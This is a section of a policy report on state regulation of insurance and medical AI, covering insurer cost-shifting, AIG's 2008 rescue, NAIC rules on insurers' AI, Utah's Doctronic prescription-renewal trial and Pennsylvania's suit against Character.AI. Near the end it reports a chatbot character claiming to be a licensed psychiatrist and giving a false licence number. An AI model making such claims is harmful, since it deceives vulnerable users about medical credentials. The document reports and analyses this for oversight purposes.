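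After heavy losses in a strict state such as California, insurers raised prices little in that state or other strict states, but raised them in lenient states such as Virginia. After losses in Virginia, they raised prices there and hardly anywhere else. Oh and colleagues estimate that prices outside the strict states would have grown 10 percentage points more slowly without this spillover, and that prices in the strict states would have grown 13 points faster if those states had regulated like the others.

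Nobody can directly observe an insurer shifting costs from one state to another. *Cross-Subsidization in Homeowners Insurance*, a set of consultants' slides on the NAIC's website, calls this cost-shifting the most debated kind of subsidy in the market. If an insurer raises prices elsewhere after a fire in California, it may simply have learned that all houses are riskier than it had thought. To test this explanation, Oh and colleagues compared postcodes on either side of state borders, where houses face nearly the same weather. After a distant disaster, prices rose more on the side with more lenient regulation, and only among insurers with large exposure to that disaster. New information about risk should have raised prices on both sides. The published version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* adds that insurers have increasingly left the states with strict regulation.

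A host-state rule may not keep the effects of a state's policy within that state. Californian officials control only Californian prices and answer only to Californians, but a homeowner in Virginia seems to pay for part of their decision. Virginia can do little about it, because the insurer can justify its rate request with company-wide figures.

### AIG in 2008

In September 2008 American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, ran short of cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Both supporters and critics of state regulation cite the case, because AIG lost money in one business that the states supervised and another that they did not.

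State insurance regulators did not supervise AIG Financial Products, which was not an insurance company. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, including swaps on about $78 billion of securities tied largely to mortgages. New York's insurance department had concluded in 2000 that a swap is not insurance if it pays whether or not the buyer suffers a loss. AIG's parent company had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because the group owned a savings bank. The office failed to stop the swaps business from endangering the group, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

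But AIG also lost about $21 billion in 2008 through its state-regulated life insurers. These companies lent their bonds to other financial firms in return for cash, and an affiliate invested much of the cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers asked for their cash back, AIG could sell the securities only at a heavy loss. State officials said they had already been pressing the company to shrink the lending programme. Even so, the life insurers needed new capital from their rescued parent, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York financed the purchase of the remaining mortgage securities for about $20 billion.

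GAO had warned about this kind of weakness in the early 1990s, after examining four failed life insurers, including Executive Life. It called deals between companies in the same group a "regulatory blind spot" because the states relied on what insurers chose to disclose. Captives and AIG's lending programme both ran through affiliates.

### Would a federal regulator do better?

Defenders of state supervision can point to how few insurers fail. Between 2008 and 2012, 465 American banks failed, while the rating agency A.M. Best reported in 2013 that failures and rescues among life and health insurers were at their lowest in half a century. Policyholders did not rush to withdraw their money from insurers the way depositors do from a weak bank.

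That comparison makes state supervision look more effective than it was. Life insurance customers usually pay a charge to withdraw money early, so insurers would face fewer runs under any regulator. Federal money also helped. Besides rescuing AIG, the Treasury invested $3.4 billion in Hartford and $950 million in Lincoln, two other large insurers. The low failure rate is good evidence that state supervision is adequate in ordinary times, but much weaker evidence that it is adequate in a crisis.

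The case for a federal regulator rests on effects that cross state lines. South Carolina had no reason to restrain captives whose failure would hurt people elsewhere, and California has little reason to consider Virginia's home insurance prices. A national regulator would have reason to consider both. Agarwal and colleagues also found that federal bank examiners were tougher than state ones. But AIG's federal supervisor had authority over the entire group and still failed.

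Much depends on how a federal role is designed. Webel and Cobb describe proposals for a full federal regulator, for national standards that states would enforce, and for an optional federal charter, which would let each insurer choose between state and federal supervision. Many large insurers liked the optional charter. It would also have given insurers the kind of choice that let the mortgage lender Countrywide change regulators in 2007.

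After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress left states as the main regulators of insurance. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a Federal Insurance Office to monitor the industry without regulating it, and let a council of federal regulators place the largest insurers under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated AIG, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife got its designation overturned in court in 2016, and the council had released the other two by late 2018.

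Even so, the possibility of federal control has prompted much of the states' reform. Webel and Cobb describe a cycle that has repeated since the 1950s, in which Congress investigates, the states reform, and both lose interest until the next failure. In 1999, a federal deadline pushed states to align their licensing of insurance agents. An opinion column in the trade magazine Rough Notes, *NAIC Analysis and Opinion*, argues that after the insurer Reliance failed, state regulators were content to pay the claims and leave the system alone because Congress was not pressing them.

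In 2026 the strain is greatest in home insurance. Jones (2025), in *The Uninsurable Future*, describes Florida's attempt to keep insurers by deregulating and California's decision to allow large price increases, and argues that neither deals with the climate change behind the losses. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) finds that insurers are moving homeowners from the ordinary market into surplus lines, a category meant for risks that licensed insurers will not take. Even states with strict rules generally do not approve prices or policy wording there, and guaranty funds usually do not pay if the insurer fails.

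## How have insurance regulators handled insurers' use of AI?

When insurers began using AI, insurance departments could oversee it with the powers they already had. Insurers use AI to set prices, choose customers, handle claims and detect fraud, and health insurers also use it to judge whether a treatment is necessary. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a policy brief against federal preemption, argues that AI does not change an insurer's legal duties. A state law against unfair discrimination applies whether an employee, an algorithm or a vendor's software made the decision.

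### From principles to a bulletin

The NAIC adopted general principles on AI in August 2020, including transparency and security. Regulators then surveyed insurers in the main lines of business about the AI they were using, including car insurers in 2021. On December 4, 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a common text that each state's insurance commissioner can issue as guidance under existing law.

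Suppose a home insurer uses a model to decide which claims to pay at once and which to send to an investigator. Under the bulletin, the insurer should have a written programme that sets out who is responsible for the model and how the company controls its risks. It should test the model for errors and bias on an ongoing basis, because a model can become less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data. If the insurer bought the model, it should check the vendor's work. It should also be ready to show an examiner its records.

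The bulletin creates no new law. A department that finds an insurer without a programme still has to show that the insurer broke an existing statute, such as the state's law on unfair claims settlement. Consumer advocates were disappointed that the bulletin left out parts of the 2020 principles on discrimination, as Hilton (2025) reported in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*.

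### Which states adopted it

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to an NAIC map (2026). Alaska took less than two months to adopt it. Eleven more jurisdictions followed by the end of May 2024, and the total reached 21 by the end of that year. Four states adopted it in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. Adoption could start quickly because a commissioner can issue a bulletin without waiting for the legislature.

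The map lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas as having their own rules. All but New York acted before the NAIC adopted its text. Texas issued guidance in 2020 and California in 2022, and Colorado's rule took effect three weeks before the NAIC's adoption.

Another 22 states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, appear on neither list. That gap is probably smaller than it looks. Ohio's insurance laws still protect a teacher in Columbus, and if her insurer also sells in Iowa, Iowa's regulator expects it to have a written programme. A national insurer seems more likely to write one programme for the whole company than to leave Ohio out. However, the map shows only that a state has acted on the subject, and the NAIC does not judge whether each state's version contains everything in the model.

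### Colorado and New York ask for more

Insurance law has traditionally treated discrimination as unfair when an insurer charges different prices to people who pose the same risk. An insurer could defend using almost any factor by showing that it predicted claims. Colorado's legislature changed that test in 2021 with SB 21-169, which covers outside data about consumers, such as credit records or shopping habits, and the models that use it.

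Under the Colorado statute, using this data is unfair if it correlates with a protected trait such as race and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, beyond what the insurance purpose reasonably explains. Suppose a life insurer's model rejects 20 per cent of Black applicants and 12 per cent of white applicants. If differences in expected claims explain 3 points of that gap, the other 5 points would be unfair. In practice, insurers and regulators can disagree about how much of a gap the risk explains.

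Since November 2023, Colorado has required life insurers that use outside consumer data to have a system for governing it and managing its risks. The state extended the rule to car and health insurers in 2025. Measuring discrimination is harder, partly because insurers usually don't record their customers' race. In 2023 Colorado's insurance division proposed that life insurers estimate race from names and addresses and compare approval rates and prices across racial groups. A gap of 5 percentage points in approvals would have led to further tests to find the data responsible. The NAIC's May 2026 list includes Colorado's governance rule and its amendments but no separate testing rule.

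New York's insurance regulator issued guidance in July 2024 for insurers that use AI or outside data to price policies or decide whom to cover. An insurer should first check whether its system disproportionately affects a protected group. If it does, the insurer should ask whether there is a legitimate reason for the effect, and then whether another method would serve the same purpose with less harm. Like the NAIC's bulletin, the guidance is based on existing law, but it gives insurers a specific method. An insurer could satisfy much of the bulletin by describing its controls, whereas Colorado and New York also expect it to examine the model's results for different groups.

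### Should there be a model law?

In May 2025, an NAIC working group asked for comments on whether states needed uniform AI statutes and how those statutes should treat vendors and smaller companies, according to the National Law Review's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). Regulators debated the idea in September and were divided.

Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, thought a model law was premature. Departments were about to test a new set of questions for examiners, and he wanted to learn what insurers were doing before writing rules for them. Ross (2025) reported that Colton Schulz, a North Dakota official, asked for an analysis of what a law would add to the bulletin. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, answered that AI changes so quickly that people could always call a rule premature.

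Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, argued that if insurance regulators did not act, other state or federal bodies would. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, had already drafted a model act that would require a qualified person to make every decision to deny a claim. Insurers' trade associations opposed it. The American Insurtech Council, an industry group, offered a milder text, *An Act on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2025), which would require an officer of each insurer to certify every year that the company complied.

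Conway repeated the call in August 2026, in an interview with Ross (2026) for *NAIC summer 2026*. When Colorado passed a general AI law that year, legislators exempted insurers because the 2021 statute already covered them. Conway said insurers had at first resisted that statute but were glad to stay with a regulator they knew.

Conway's account explains why commissioners and insurers might both want a model law. It gives less reason to think policyholders would be better off, because it concerns who regulates, not how strict the rules would be. Ommen's argument for waiting is reasonable only if regulators use the time to collect evidence, so the examiners' new questions are important.

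### What examiners ask

The NAIC calls those questions the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. An examiner can use them when checking an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) notes that they do not produce a rating or a certificate. Twelve states began a trial of the supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida and Louisiana had neither adopted the bulletin nor appeared on the NAIC's list of states with their own rules, so a department can evidently examine insurers' AI without either.

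The August 2026 draft, in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts. In the first, an insurer counts its AI systems in each area of business, such as marketing or claims, and reports how many models directly affect customers or could seriously affect its finances. If the answers suggest little risk, the examiner can stop there. The second part covers the written programme and includes questions about whether a person reviews decisions and whether the company cut staff when it introduced a system.

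In the third part, the insurer lists each high-risk model's version number and developer, and states whether it can modify the model, when it last tested it and whether any regulator has taken action over it. In the last part, the insurer goes through 24 kinds of data, from weather and driving behaviour to voice analysis and social media, and names any vendor that supplied them. Insurers decide for themselves which models count as high-risk, which is an obvious weakness, although examiners can ask for a full list of models and the reasoning behind each rating.

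The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, wanted regulators to drop the questions about data and to exclude generalised linear models. Insurers have used these statistical formulas in pricing for decades, and regulators already review many of them. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society disputed that these models are easy to understand, telling regulators that once one has more than about a dozen factors and 100,000 records, nobody can explain why a factor has the weight it does. The August draft kept the data questions and has insurers count these older models separately from generative AI.

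The trial has improved the questions, but regulators have not published findings about insurers. The insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff said in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* that regulators mainly wanted "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". Officials from the twelve states have held calls nearly every week, which should help them learn from one another. But the answers are harder to compare because some states put the questions into scheduled examinations, others sent them as separate questionnaires, and each state could change them. Departments also keep the answers confidential, so researchers and other outsiders cannot check them.

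The NAIC planned to consider a final version at its national meeting in autumn 2026. Under a new state requirement, California insurers will have to assess how AI and other long-term risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

### The vendor that no department licenses

Suppose a vendor analyses aerial photographs and sells insurers a condition score for each roof in Ohio. An insurer raises the Columbus teacher's premium because of a low score, and she suspects that the vendor scored her neighbour's roof instead of hers. Liu described the same worry about his own house. Ohio's insurance department can demand an explanation from the insurer, but the insurer may know little more than the score. The vendor knows how the model works, but it sells no insurance and usually needs no licence from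 the department.

The bulletin deals with this by holding the insurer responsible. That works if the insurer can test the model and refuse to use a bad one. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told regulators that insurers can struggle to get vendors to accept testing or give notice of important updates, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). A vendor's update can change how a system behaves without any action by the insurer. One flaw could also affect every insurer that relies on the same vendor.

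In October 2025 regulators were considering whether to register vendors or take the stricter step of licensing them, according to NOLHGA (2025), the national association of life and health guaranty funds. The first draft, published that December, covered vendors whose products insurers used in pricing, claims, marketing, fraud detection and reviews of medical treatment. It would have required those vendors to register, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. The life insurers' association objected that a compulsory system was unnecessary because the bulletin already gave guidance on vendors, according to Gyger and Bayerle's *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026).

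By July 2026 regulators had made the registry voluntary and limited its first phase to pricing and customer selection in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. A vendor would register once with the NAIC, and many states could use the information. Each year a senior manager would attest that the vendor's data and models complied with insurance law wherever insurers used them. The vendor would also report important changes, and the insurer or the vendor would file the models with the states.

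If a vendor refused to cooperate, a state could forbid its insurers to use the vendor's products. Insurers would remain fully responsible for following the law. The power to ban products is the strongest part of the proposal because it gives a state power over vendors it does not license through the insurers it does. State medical boards had no similar way to put pressure on the telehealth company Done.

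The roof-scoring company ZestyAI supports replacing separate state systems with a single registry. But it argues that a vendor cannot promise legal compliance in every state, because insurers decide how to use its scores. It also wants written notice and time to fix a problem before a state bans a product. Trade secrets are also in dispute, because some states' open-records laws may not protect what vendors submit. Regulators were discussing this soon after a cybersecurity incident at the NAIC, which is unlikely to ease vendors' concerns about confidentiality.

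A trade association of mutual insurers questioned the need for the framework because its members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute asked why registration should not be compulsory if it helped both regulators and insurers. Jason Lapham, the Colorado official leading the work, expected insurers to encourage their vendors to register.

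Regulators had not settled whether NAIC staff would judge the quality of a vendor's controls or only check that the documents existed. Lapham also did not know whether one state could see another's concerns about the same model. That is a serious omission, since a flaw in a model that insurers use nationally may first be discovered in a single state. The first phase would also leave out claims and medical reviews, where a wrong decision can leave a patient without treatment.

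### Has insurers' conduct changed?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the bulletin changed how insurers use AI. Comparing states that adopted it with states that did not would be hard, because many insurers sell in both and probably follow one set of procedures. A study would do better to follow the same insurers over time and record how often they test their models and what they do when a test finds a problem.

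The evidence comes mostly from what regulators and advisers have noticed. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told regulators in June 2026 that companies were making real progress on board oversight, lists of their AI systems and checks on vendors. In August, Ommen asked Imsirovic whether insurers were starting to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic had mostly heard about them in conversation and had not seen much documentation, although AM Best does not formally collect it. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the NAIC adopted a bulletin calling for a written programme. Imsirovic most consistently heard that a human was involved, which reveals little unless that person has the time and authority to overrule the system.

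The clearest sign that insurers have changed their conduct comes from Colorado, where Lapham said some had decided not to use a model, or not to use it for a particular purpose. Lapham gave no numbers, and the law may not have been the reason for these decisions. Dropping a model could also hurt customers who would have gotten a lower price from it.

The evidence about examinations is firmer. Insurance departments in the twelve trial states have asked insurers detailed questions about AI, in some cases as part of examinations they had already planned. But the NAIC's accounts of the trial do not describe any case in which those questions led a department to find a harmful model or an insurer to correct one.

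## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

Since December 2025, Utah has let an AI system built by the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions, a job state law reserves for licensed clinicians, and has collected data on the results. The trial runs in a sandbox, a programme in which a state suspends named rules for an approved company for a limited time and under set conditions. The trial is closer to the kind of experiment Brandeis had in mind than the work of insurance departments, which have mostly asked companies about AI they already use.

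Utah's legislature created the sandbox in 2024, along with an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. Companies in any industry can apply. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the programme is for products that lack a good route to market because current law is unclear or forbids them. Before Doctronic, the office had signed agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to the National Law Review.

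### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions through an agreement, without rewriting its prescribing law. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all the parties signed in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI renews a prescription. It also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The AI must meet most of a telehealth provider's duties, but it need not keep a medical record for each patient.

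Doctronic must still obey federal law and every state law that the agreement does not waive, including privacy law, and injured patients can still sue. The company must tell users they are dealing with AI, send the office monthly data and report any harm it learns of. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12. The first 12 months began at signing, but the service went live more than a month later, in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

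The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic cannot legally offer the service without the state's continuing consent, so Utah has a kind of power over it that state medical boards never had over the telehealth company Done.

Utah can waive only its own rules, however. Federal law also does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's trial therefore depends on the agency's decision not to intervene.

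### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in Provo takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and her prescription has expired. Her pharmacist can give her an emergency supply but cannot renew the prescription, so she would normally have to contact a doctor. With Doctronic, she opens a free account, proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, to see whether a doctor has recently changed her dose. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects she has had and what else she takes.

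If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and tells the pharmacist that an AI made the decision. If they don't, it refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah, and she can ask for one at any point. She pays $4, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

The agreement initially covered 192 drugs, including common treatments for diabetes, depression and high cholesterol. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injections as a precaution. The AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician.

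Under the agreement, doctors' supervision of Doctronic loosens in three phases. A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Published descriptions of these phases differ. Medical Economics reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean many more checks. Fierce Healthcare reported that the second phase would cover only 10 per cent of cases, which would mean far fewer. The difference matters because the second phase is the first in which patients receive drugs before a doctor reviews the decision. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the protocol may have changed since 2025.

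### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026, when every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. The first reviewer wanted more information on the rest, so a second doctor looked at them. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. The doctors thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overly cautious.

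The reviewers worked with Doctronic. The number of cases behind the percentages wasn't published, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it contained 200 requests, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals. The first doctor would have accepted 131 of them and the second another 9, leaving 4 that neither endorsed. About 17 of the 56 referrals would have been unnecessary.

A sample of 144 renewals can show whether the system usually agrees with doctors, but it is too small to reliably detect rare, dangerous errors. If the AI made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, there would be an 87 per cent chance that the sample contained none.

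The 97 per cent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the second doctor looked only at cases that the first had not approved. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have given a second doctor a sample of the approved cases. The doctors judged each renewal on what the AI had learned from the patient, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and both doctors could all wrongly approve the renewal.

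Boyd's office told the medical board in a slide deck, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some disagreement between competent doctors is normal, so this result is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about patients' health. About three months after launch, officials wrote in a status report, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. They had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most.

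The same status report disclosed that outside security testers had found potential weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block unauthorised supplies of controlled drugs. This conclusion addresses only part of the concern, because the service is open to any Utah resident, including people who might try to misuse it.

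About seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the office had started an independent review and that the trial was still in its first phase. The review should be much more informative than the company's figures if the reviewers examine the original cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the results from the first five months will describe an older version of the system.

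### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the trial only after patients could use the system, and it objected that nobody had consulted it. It also argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust a dose, notice a new side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps.

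The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office had adopted many of their suggestions. They saw no reason to stop because a doctor was still checking every renewal. They added that the board's role was advisory and that it should have approved its letter at a public meeting.

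On May 21, the board members present ratified the letter unanimously and voted to meet the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

Texas's experience with Teladoc is a reason to ask whether Utah's doctors were protecting their own business. All 11 signers of the Utah letter were doctors or physician assistants, and neither of the board's two public members signed it. But the Utah board had a better argument than the Texas board, because it was objecting to a system that would eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, while Teladoc's doctors made every decision themselves. The Utah board also had no vote on the trial, so the office could take its advice without giving it a veto over a competitor.

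The dispute seems to have improved the trial. Critics had pointed out that Doctronic could see which drugs a patient had collected but not the full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring the full record. It replied that many renewals already happen without one, as when a telehealth doctor has never met the patient or a busy clinic approves a queue of requests. But it conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

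The office decided against a strict requirement, partly because an estimated 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might be excluded. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. This compromise is sensible while a doctor checks every case, but it will be harder to defend once the AI issues renewals by itself, unless the office has found by then that patients without records do no worse.

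In the memorandum, the office also proposed removing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and similar drugs from the list. It wanted patients on blood thinners to see a doctor regularly and have current laboratory results on file, and patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone to have a blood test. Yet in the same memorandum the office said the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its reviewers had either missed these drugs before launch or changed their minds about them, and either way the board's complaint about consultation looks stronger.

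The state missed a more basic problem in Doctronic's terms of service. It had promised that patients would keep their legal remedies, but the terms disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. About five months after the first patients could have relied on those terms, the office told Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals.

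Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, thinks the trial deserves serious analysis rather than outright dismissal. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello argues that it addresses a real problem, because many patients struggle to see a doctor and doctors often handle renewal requests by email without pay. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warns that courts have not settled whether an AI company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic reports that it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello also worries that approval for one limited use can quickly lead to much wider ones. The state has since listed Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

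The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". Even a perfect agreement rate would not answer this objection, because it concerns who should decide rather than how often the AI is right.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah approved more trials before Doctronic's final results were in. In mid-March 2026 it signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The chatbot may not renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

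Legion's agreement sets a minimum rate at which doctors must agree with the AI, whereas Doctronic's only requires the company to measure that rate. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they check in advance, and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Neither of Doctronic's rates, 91 per cent and 97 per cent, would meet Legion's first standard, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

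The largest step came in October 2026, when Nolla Health announced that it had permission to let AI write first prescriptions, starting with acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case within about a week. After that, doctors check a tenth of prescriptions each month, as well as every case involving a side effect or a referral. To move from one stage to the next, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

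Doctronic's results provide little evidence about Nolla, because diagnosing a skin condition from images is a different task from renewing a drug that a doctor chose. Acne is a fairly safe condition to start with. But Nolla sells its service by subscription, from $4.99 a month, and the telehealth company Cerebral showed how a subscription business can come to depend on prescribing.

Utah corrected one flaw in the Doctronic agreement when it wrote Nolla's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts the 12-month trial when customers can use the product, so delays before launch do not shorten it. Another change is less favourable to patients, because the clause preserving their right to seek legal remedies refers only to physical harm, whereas Doctronic's covers any harm.

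That month Utah also added three pilots to the programme, in areas that include drug management and women's health. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company August now has a pilot too, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's experiment.

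Their involvement could give the trials better medical records and doctors who do not work for the AI companies. It also creates a conflict of interest to manage, because clinicians from both institutions belong to the group that reviews proposals for the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*. The office had about 40 more proposals to assess when it briefed the medical board. It is small and missed a malpractice waiver in its best-known trial, so it may struggle to supervise many more.

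### Did Doctronic shop for a lenient state?

Oskowitz said Doctronic chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". Choosing its regulator did not give the company what banks and insurers gained by choosing theirs, because Utah's waiver covers only Utah residents and pharmacists licensed there. Doctronic has doctors in all fifty states and sells video visits for $39, but a patient in Ohio who wants a renewal still needs one of those doctors. This is a host-state rule, so Ohio has given up none of its authority.

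Utah could still be too lenient with the companies it attracts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is supposed to both protect the public and foster innovation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the failure of its most prominent trial would embarrass it. State bank examiners had similar reasons to be gentle with local banks. Utah officials insist that they have no interest in any company's finances. Their record is mixed, since they rejected the board's request within a day but then imposed stricter conditions on Doctronic.

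Those conditions could weaken if states compete for such trials. Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Hooper Lundy expects disputes like Utah's elsewhere, because Arizona, Delaware and Texas have not settled who oversees AI used in medical care.

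### How good is the experiment?

Of the four conditions for a useful state experiment, Utah's trial comes closest to meeting the requirement that harm stay within the state. The patients live in Utah, agree to take part and can vote against the officials who approved the trial. Utah also publishes results well by the standards of state regulation. Anyone can read the Doctronic agreement, the board's letter and the office's reasons for changing the rules, whereas insurance departments keep companies' answers about AI confidential. Other states have noticed Utah's trials, which came up in many discussions at a national conference in spring 2026, according to members of Utah's medical board who attended.

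The weakest part of the trial is how it measures results. Legion and Nolla have different pass marks, while Doctronic's agreement sets none and includes no comparison group of patients who get their prescriptions in the usual way. The office does not know how patients who choose an AI renewal differ from those who don't. If those who choose it are healthier, the system will look safer than it is. If they would otherwise have gone without their drugs, a simple count of side effects would leave out the system's main benefit.

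A stronger trial would randomly offer some eligible patients an AI renewal and others a prompt renewal by a doctor. Independent reviewers would judge both sets of decisions without knowing which ones the AI had made, and the state would track missed doses and hospital visits. This would cost much more than collecting monthly reports, and most of the benefit would go to other states, so Utah has little reason to pay for it alone.

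The condition that a company cannot choose its regulator holds for patients, since Utah's looser rules apply only within the state, but a company can choose which regulators test its system. Doctronic volunteered for Utah's trial, negotiated its terms and can propose different ones in other states with sandboxes. If those states used Utah's measures and the same version of the system, they could check its results on new patients. If each state accepts its own pass mark, a company could present its best result to the next state, and officials there could not tell whether the AI had improved or the test had become easier.

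## Can a licence written for clinicians fit an AI system?

Utah agreed not to treat Doctronic as an unlicensed practitioner, but on May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and medical board sued Character Technologies, asking a court to treat it as one. The company's Character.AI platform lets people chat with AI characters that other users have designed.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

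The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) sets out the state's case. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He typed that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid medical licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

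Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful for any person to practise medicine, or "attempt to offer" to practise it, without a licence. The medical board can ask a court to stop the conduct without showing that anyone was hurt. Ohio's board might similarly argue that the California company in the blood-pressure example is practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. If that argument works, a licensing board can act against a company that has never held a licence.

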